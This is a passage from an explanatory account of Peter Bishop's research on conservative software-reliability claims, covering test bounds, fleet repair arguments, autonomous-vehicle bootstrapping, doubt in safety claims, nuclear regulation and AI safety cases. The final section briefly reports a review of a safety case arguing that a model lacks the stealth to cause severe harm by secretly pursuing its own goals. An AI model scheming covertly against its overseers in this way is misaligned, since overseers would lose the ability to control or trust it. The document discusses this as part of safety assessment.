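The expert who was 99% sure of 0.00001 can therefore claim 0.001 after only four failure-free demands. But the bound never falls below y, however many demands succeed, because the worst case puts the rest of the belief exactly at y. To claim a lower figure, the expert must state something more, such as a probability that the system has no faults. The table shows the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand for an expert who begins with 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005.

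| Failure-free demands | No stated belief in perfection | 50% belief in perfection | 90% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

These figures depend on the same conditions as the standard test calculation and apply only to the next demand. An expert who wants the chance that a system will survive a lifetime of demands has to calculate a new worst case.

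### Does software have to be ultra-reliable?

Under aviation standards, catastrophic failures of a function should occur no more than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Realistic testing can usually demonstrate only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) compared the demonstrable rate with the accident record. If each aircraft had 100 critical systems that failed at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the world's airliners, which fly about 50 million hours a year, could have 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number was about 40 a year from all causes. Aircraft software is therefore much more reliable than tests can prove, but the evidence for this comes only after it has been in service.

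His way round the problem was to stop treating the failure rate as fixed. When a failure reveals a software fault, engineers can remove the fault from every aircraft in the fleet. Suppose that they diagnose and correct it with probability p_fix after each failure, and that the fleet stays on the ground while they try. The fault then causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone, however large the fleet is. Not every failure causes an accident either, since the pilot or a backup system may cope. If a failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, and the software starts with N dangerous faults, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

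N × p_acc / p_fix

This formula does not use the failure rate, so the bound is useful where a mistake in the specification has made the test results misleading, provided that N includes such mistakes.

Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, a one-in-ten chance of fixing it after each failure, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a failure causes an accident. The fleet would then have 10 failures and 0.01 accidents over its lifetime. If the aircraft keep flying while the fault is being fixed, more failures can happen, and the totals then depend on the failure rate. For a fleet that grows by ten units a month and software that fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour, a three-month delay raises the figures to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

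Bishop calculated an average of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour over five years of sales, close to the target. Without repairs, the average would have been 10⁻⁷. He put the fleet's total use at 16 million hours, but his formula for a growing fleet gives only about half that, so the average should be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. This is still nearly 40 times lower than the rate with pilots and backups alone. The software's initial reliability matters little. If it initially failed a hundred times as often, at 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵ per hour, there would be only about four times as many accidents.

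The argument depends heavily on its inputs. N is as hard to estimate as it was in the 1990s, and the example assumes that thorough testing and analysis leave one fault. The argument also requires that repairs introduce no new faults elsewhere and that an unsuccessful repair does not raise the failure rate. It may also be unfair, because a low average over the fleet's life can hide a higher risk for the people who fly first. Bishop called the approach "potentially controversial" and noted that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind, but he thought they might accept this one in support of a claim that the critical code has no faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the software never caused an accident.

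The formula can also help designers decide where to spend money. For example, recording more flight data makes faults easier to diagnose, and may be cheaper than hunting for the last few before release. Bishop was still recommending the argument three years later in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers (Bishop, 2016). He wrote that it requires some fallback in the wider system, few dangerous faults, and a fairly high chance of fixing any that appear.

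### Tests with the wrong profile, and tests of separate parts

Bishop's next two papers with Povyakalo returned to the ordinary test calculation and dealt with two common reasons it may not apply. Both papers concern confidence bounds based on test results, so neither requires an expert's opinion as a starting point.

The 2017 paper covers tests whose mix of demands differs from that in real use. This can happen when testers don't know the operational profile in advance or when it changes later. The paper shows how to estimate a confidence bound in such cases, and examines what an assessor can claim under different kinds of uncertainty about the profile.

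Suppose testers run 4,600 demands without a failure, and 460 of them belong to a rare class, such as a broken pipe. If real use has the same mix, they can claim a pfd of about 0.001 at 99% confidence. But if broken pipes make up 20% of real demands instead of 10%, the worst case is that every fault affects only broken-pipe demands. The 460 tests of that class support a pfd of only 0.01 within it, and 20% of 0.01 is 0.002, so doubling the share of broken pipes doubles the pfd that the testers can claim. If they had left that class out, the tests would have provided no evidence about it.

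The 2020 paper deals with systems that cannot be tested as a whole, perhaps because the parts are never all available at once. Bishop and Povyakalo gave a general method for combining successful tests of separate components into a bound for the system, and a way of dividing the tests among the components to get the lowest bound. The method does not assume that the components fail independently. According to Adelard's summary, well-allocated component tests are as effective as tests of the complete system for some designs.

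That last feature makes a big difference for diverse software. Suppose that a shutdown system has two programs, either of which can shut the reactor down, and that each passes 4,600 separate tests. Each program alone has an upper bound on its pfd of about 0.001 at 99% confidence, and someone who assumed that the programs fail independently would multiply the two bounds and claim one in a million. A cautious assessor has to allow for both programs failing on exactly the same demands. If they share a pfd of p, the chance that both pass all their tests is (1 − p)^9,200, which falls to 1% when p is about 0.0005. The second program therefore halves the bound, whereas assuming independence would divide it by a thousand.

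If instead the system needs both programs to work, the worst case is that they fail on different demands, so the system's pfd is the sum of theirs. The chance that both programs pass all their tests depends on almost the same sum, so 4,600 failure-free tests of each program still support a bound of about 0.001 on the system's pfd. An assessor who calculated a separate bound for each program and added the two would get 0.002, which is needlessly pessimistic.

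### Are worst-case results too pessimistic?

Bishop and colleagues raised the objection that a bound assuming the worst about everything may be too weak to justify licensing any useful system, but answered that a little more evidence removes most of the pessimism. In the table above, ten failure-free demands reduce the first figure by a factor of twelve.

Much of that improvement, however, depends on what the expert believed at the start. By the standard calculation, 1,000 failure-free demands alone support a pfd of only 0.0046 at 99% confidence. The expert in the table gets 0.0005, about nine times lower, because the expert was already 99% sure of that figure. The formula is conservative about everything the expert leaves unspecified, but it uses the stated confidence as given, so an overconfident expert will get an optimistic answer.

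The belief in perfection has the same weakness. The 2011 paper suggests that experts would find it easier to say "there is a chance they got it completely right" than to put a number on a tiny pfd. That seems reasonable for a very simple, formally verified system, but in 2002 Bishop and Bloomfield had thought such beliefs difficult to justify and had advised testing as if one fault remained. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues developed the idea in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, modelling how the probability that a simple system will never fail in its operating environment should change as people see it work without failure.

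Assessors can also reduce the pessimism by learning more about the program. In 2013 Bishop, Bloomfield and Lukasz Cyra combined proof with testing for the software in a smart sensor, an instrument with its own microprocessor. They first checked that the sensor's output never reverses direction as its input rises. If the output is correct for inputs of 10 and 11, the output for any input in between must lie between those two outputs. A limited set of tests can therefore guarantee a maximum error over the whole range, without relying on a statistical worst case. The method took relatively little effort, but it works only for functions with this property.

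### What if the tests are not independent?

The formula (1 − p)^n treats each test as independent, and many practising engineers distrust it for software. IEC 61508 allows statistical claims of this kind, but DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, does not.

Bishop's own work from the 1980s shows why the objection matters. He and Pullen had found that failures come in bursts when inputs change slowly. In an extreme case, a program might run for 4,600 cycles without failing while its inputs change only once every 100 cycles. If the program has no memory of earlier cycles, it has faced only 46 different tests. Those tests support a pfd of about 0.095 at 99% confidence, whereas counting every cycle would give 0.001.

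Testers of a protection system can do a lot to keep the tests independent. They can draw each simulated emergency separately from the operational profile and reset the system before the next one. Independence then comes from how they choose the tests, even though the software is deterministic. Testers have no such control over the inputs in a record of normal operation.

The papers from this period relax other assumptions more than the assumption that tests are independent. The 2020 method allows components to fail together, but still requires independent tests of each. The 2017 method corrects for the wrong mix of demands, but not for successive demands that resemble each other. The basic 2013 bound comes closest to avoiding the assumption, because it counts failures and repairs instead of using a test record. However, it requires a different kind of independence, in which the chance of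 fixing a fault is the same after every failure, regardless of how many earlier attempts have failed. If engineers cannot reproduce a fault on the ground, every attempt to fix it may fail.

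## Autonomous vehicles, doubt, nuclear regulation and AI, 2022 to 2026

The cybersecurity company NCC Group bought Adelard in April 2022. Bishop has stayed on as its Chief Scientist and holds a part-time university post. He also works on safety assurance for Britain's programme of new nuclear power stations, according to City St George's. His main theoretical papers since the sale, all written with Povyakalo and Strigini, are about systems so new that they have little or no operating record.

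### Why nobody can prove a self-driving car safe in advance

In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, testers would need to drive it 275 million miles without a death. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) cited this figure in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* and added that strong prior beliefs do not help enough. Assessors who were already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles.

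For conventional software, engineers can also check the program against its requirements. Key functions of self-driving cars depend on machine learning, which undermines the established methods of checking, so most of the evidence has to come from driving. Manufacturers often add a safety monitor, a separate subsystem that brakes or takes other emergency action when it detects danger. This does not make the statistical evidence easier to obtain, because the monitor's effectiveness depends on the particular car it is attached to.

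Bishop and his co-authors proposed that an assessor estimate the chance that a fleet will get through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap caused by its self-driving functions. This is a more modest claim than a failure rate for the car's whole life. If the period passes safely, the record supports a claim about a longer period or a larger fleet. Developers already introduce new systems gradually in this way. Bishop and his co-authors called the practice "confidence bootstrapping" and worked out how much confidence it justifies.

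### How far a clean record reaches

The simplest version of the model starts with a probability P that the vehicle has no dangerous design faults at all, so that its pfd is zero. (A demand here can be a trip or a mile.) The assessor says nothing about how bad the vehicle might be otherwise. Suppose that it has completed T demands without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know about the next kT. If a faulty vehicle would have had a chance s of getting through the first T demands, the probability of no mishap in the next kT is

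(P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × s)

The assessor doesn't know s, so uses the value that gives the lowest answer. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, which gives an answer of 94%. The worst fault is again one of middling frequency, with a 69% chance of having stayed hidden so far but only a 16% chance of staying hidden over the next period, which is five times as long.

The table shows how sure an assessor must be at the start that the vehicle is fault-free.

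| Further use, as a multiple of past use | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Over short distances, much of the confidence in a prediction can come from the vehicle's record of driving without failure. An assessor who initially sees only a 50% chance that the vehicle is fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will drive another fifth of the distance already covered without failing. To predict failure-free driving over a hundred times the past distance, the assessor's initial confidence that the vehicle is fault-free must be almost as high as the confidence required in the prediction.

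These multiples refer to total use, so a growing fleet reaches them sooner. With a constant fleet and k = 5, one safe year supports the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time and reaches six times its first-year total after √6, or about 2.45, years. One safe year then supports only about another year and a half.

Bishop and colleagues gave the example of a vehicle for a closed site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years as a pilot, and production then adds ten a month. With P = 0.92, the pilot would support ten more years of operation if the fleet stayed at five, but the planned growth cuts this to ten months. If production starts at three a month and rises to ten a month after a year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator or manufacturer can therefore control the risk through the rate of production.

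Meanwhile, the accepted risk is a 5% chance of a mishap within each such period. The pilot is a special case because it has no earlier record, so the worst-case risk for its first trips is the whole initial doubt of 8%. The assessor can also expect at most an 8% chance of a mishap over the fleet's entire life, since a fault-free vehicle never has a mishap of this kind.

Hardly anyone could claim a substantial chance that a car on public roads has no dangerous faults. The paper instead uses a small bound on the accident rate and treats the rate as zero for a short time. In its example, the developers are 80% confident that the car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and want a 90% chance of no mishap. After one test car drives 10,000 kilometres in a month, the developers can run three cars the following month. Nine cars in the third month bring the total to 13 vehicle-months,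 enough for the nine to continue for another 4.3 months. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, because even a car that only just meets the bound has only a 1% chance of an accident over that period.

After that, the bound limits further progress because, as in the 2011 work, no amount of safe operation can take the estimate below it. Developers then need other evidence, such as more simulation or proofs of particular safety properties.

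A mishap also reduces confidence to zero, and the model has no way to continue after it. Bishop and his co-authors thought this reasonable in the early days, when an accident would be a strong alarm signal. The model is unsuitable for a large fleet, because even acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents. They left the case of a few mishaps to future research.

### When the past does not represent the future

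The model assumes that the pfd stays the same, but developers update self-driving cars often, and traffic changes too. A driving record from summer is weak evidence of how reliably a car will drive in winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will later drive.

The authors accepted much of this objection. They expected the assumption to hold for vehicles in mines and factories, where operators avoid changing safety-critical functions. For cars on public roads, they expected it to hold only for short periods between upgrades. They argued that a developer who can show convincingly that an upgrade does not reduce safety may count the old version's record as if it belonged to the new one. Any error would then understate the new version's safety. The same argument applies when a vehicle's surroundings become safer. But the developer must still show that nothing got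 worse, which may be hard for a retrained machine-learning system.

Later researchers have tried to make the calculation account for doubt about the change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on using safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change is an improvement.

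*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to an easier setting, where adverse situations make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. With no earlier record, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting give a conservative confidence of 84.4%. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 89.9%. A longer record from the old setting would add little, because the confidence is limited by the assessor's prior beliefs, including how far they trust the comparison between the two settings.

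### Doubt about the safety claim itself

The bootstrapping paper starts from an assessor who admits to some doubt. Regulators usually approve aircraft and reactors based on claims that everyone treats as true once they are accepted. Accepted claims sometimes prove badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cited the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. They called this uncertainty an "elephant in the room". The 2022 paper gives two older examples: the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

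Suppose that an assessor has confidence p_L in a claimed pfd of at most q_L, and is sure that the pfd is no worse than q_H even if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

If q_H is 1, this is the x + y − xy bound from 2011. With a claim of one in a billion, 99% confidence in it and a q_H of one in 1,000, the result is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the claimed figure. Nearly all of the result comes from the 1% doubt.

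Safe operation lowers the bound, but this can take a long time. An assessor with 80% confidence in a pfd of 0.00001 needs about 1,000 accident-free demands to reach a bound of 0.0001.

The second paper, *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025), adds fall-back arguments, which support a weaker claim in case the main one fails. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk on the joint work, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, and the other 10% have one of one in 100. A passenger on a new model would then face a risk of up to about one in 1,000.

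Now suppose, as an invented extension, that separate evidence supports a fall-back figure of one in 10,000, and that this evidence covers nine-tenths of the cases in which the main claim is wrong. The bound becomes

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

The fall-back argument has reduced the risk about ninefold, although it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. Strigini thought this explained why regulators like to see such material. The argument's benefit shrinks as safe flights accumulate, because the flight record then makes the worst possibilities implausible.

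The advice to decision-makers follows from the formula. Companies and regulators should state the doubt openly and study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Designers should provide fall-back arguments as well as layers of physical protection. Operators should introduce new systems in small numbers and monitor near misses as well as accidents. Regulators and industry already take many of these precautions, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledged, but usually without including the doubt in the official figures.

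The 99% and the one in 1,000 in their example are illustrations, so the argument will be of limited practical use until someone has better figures. In his slides, Strigini promised an analysis of Airworthiness Directives, the orders that require owners to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft. That analysis could supply some. Even then, one technology's history may be a poor guide to the next. There may also be reasons for leaving doubt out of official claims. In an earlier talk, Strigini (2023) asked whether the present "fictitious separation" between risk and uncertainty has advantages for society, such as preventing some forms of corruption in the approval process.

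### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

In its interim findings in 2025, the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reported that the nuclear regulator protected safety well, but that people in the industry considered the system slow, inefficient and costly. In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a comment published on 8 September, Bishop (2025) agreed that the report made some valid points. He limited himself to control and instrumentation, the field he knew.

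The first point was proportionality. UK law requires operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Taskforce had heard that people took this principle to extremes and that operators were reluctant to resist the regulator's demands. Bishop had seen no examples of operators pushing back, but he had seen regulation work well, for example when a design was refused because it let a less critical system change the behaviour of a more critical one. He suggested that operators and regulators agree on ground rules away from the pressure of a particular project, through CINIF, an industry forum that includes both and funds research. Adelard was leading two CINIF projects, one on proportionate assurance for simple smart devices such as pressure sensors and the other on how to balance a supplier's evidence of good development against independent checks.

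The second was the shortage of qualified staff. Britain built few nuclear plants for decades, so few people have experience, and novel reactor designs now also need licensing. Because training takes time, Bishop wanted to avoid duplicated work in the meantime by building a fleet of reactors to one design, as France has done. The regulator would license the design once and then assess only the site and environmental questions for each further station. He considered this the most realistic short-term improvement, especially for small modular reactors, which Britain would need in large numbers.

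A bigger gain would come if countries recognised each other's licensing decisions, but Bishop did not expect this in the short or medium term. He had worked on two research projects for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and had seen how much its rule-based approach differs from the UK's, which is goal-based and more probabilistic. Regulators from nine countries, not including the United States or France, have agreed a common position on safety-critical software. Such a position covers only what all the members accept, so meeting it would not be enough to satisfy any one national regulator. Regulators could instead accredit each other's systems as different but equally rigorous, but he thought this was also very unlikely to happen soon.

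Adelard sells nuclear assessment services and would benefit from more CINIF research, though a single licensed design would presumably reduce the demand for assessments. Bishop did not discuss the main technical drawback of a fleet, that every station would share the same design faults. His 2013 work suggests a partial answer, since a fault found at one station can be corrected at all of them, but this helps only if the first failure is not a disaster.

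### What is known of his position on AI

Bishop has made no known public statement on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). None of the titles on his university publication list is about either subject.

His closest published remarks are in the 2022 paper, which he wrote with two co-authors. Besides the point about verification, they warned that attempts to repair a machine-learning system, or a very complex conventional one, might not reduce its pfd, which might only "oscillate up and down". This weakens his 2013 argument for fleets, which assumed that repairs do no harm. They concluded that gradual deployment was even more important for systems based on machine learning.

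In April 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator, published Adelard research on the safety of AI in nuclear systems with the authors' names removed, so its findings cannot be attributed to Bishop. His colleague Stroud (2026) outlined the research in a May talk, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*. The report treats the AI as one part of an "AI-modulated system" and considers how well the rest of the system tolerates the AI's failures, and how automatic devices or people can supervise the AI and step in. Most of the problems it identifies would arise in any safety-critical industry.

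Several of them concern the evidence for a safety case. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no complete statement of what it should do, and its behaviour does not correspond directly to anything its designers wrote down. UK nuclear safety arguments normally have two "legs": evidence that the supplier developed the system well, and independent measures to build confidence in it. For AI, it is unclear what good development practice is, and the independent checks may be limited to testing the system from outside. If so, much would depend on statistical testing, whose limits Bishop has described throughout his career. The report also discusses unexpected behaviour and people's tendency to credit AI with understanding it does not have.

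Stroud argued that AI alone cannot make AI trustworthy, and that nobody can justify confidence in a system without understanding it. He thanked Bishop among other colleagues.

The clearest link between Bishop's work and frontier AI is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), recommends that AI developers and regulators adopt the method. Both that paper and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cite Adelard's safety case manual and the 2010 survey by Bloomfield and Bishop, but not Bishop's 1998 paper. The 2026 paper adapts claims, arguments and evidence to systems whose abilities and risks people may discover only after they start using them. One of its templates is for AI that changes through updates and retraining, where each change may invalidate earlier evidence.

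Bloomfield, but not Bishop, was one of the reviewers in Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would require the stealth of a top human expert. The reviewers used a later form of Adelard's notation to examine each step of the argument. They objected that severe harm does not require stealth, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024.

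*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds up the doubts in part of a safety case that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, every claim needs at least 95% confidence, and if one has exactly 95%, all the others must be certain. By the same arithmetic, ten claims held with 99% confidence each may support only 90% confidence in the conclusion. These figures don't measure how bad things could be if the conclusion is wrong, which Bishop and his co-authors represented by q_H. Assessors have little history from which to estimate q_H for a frontier model.
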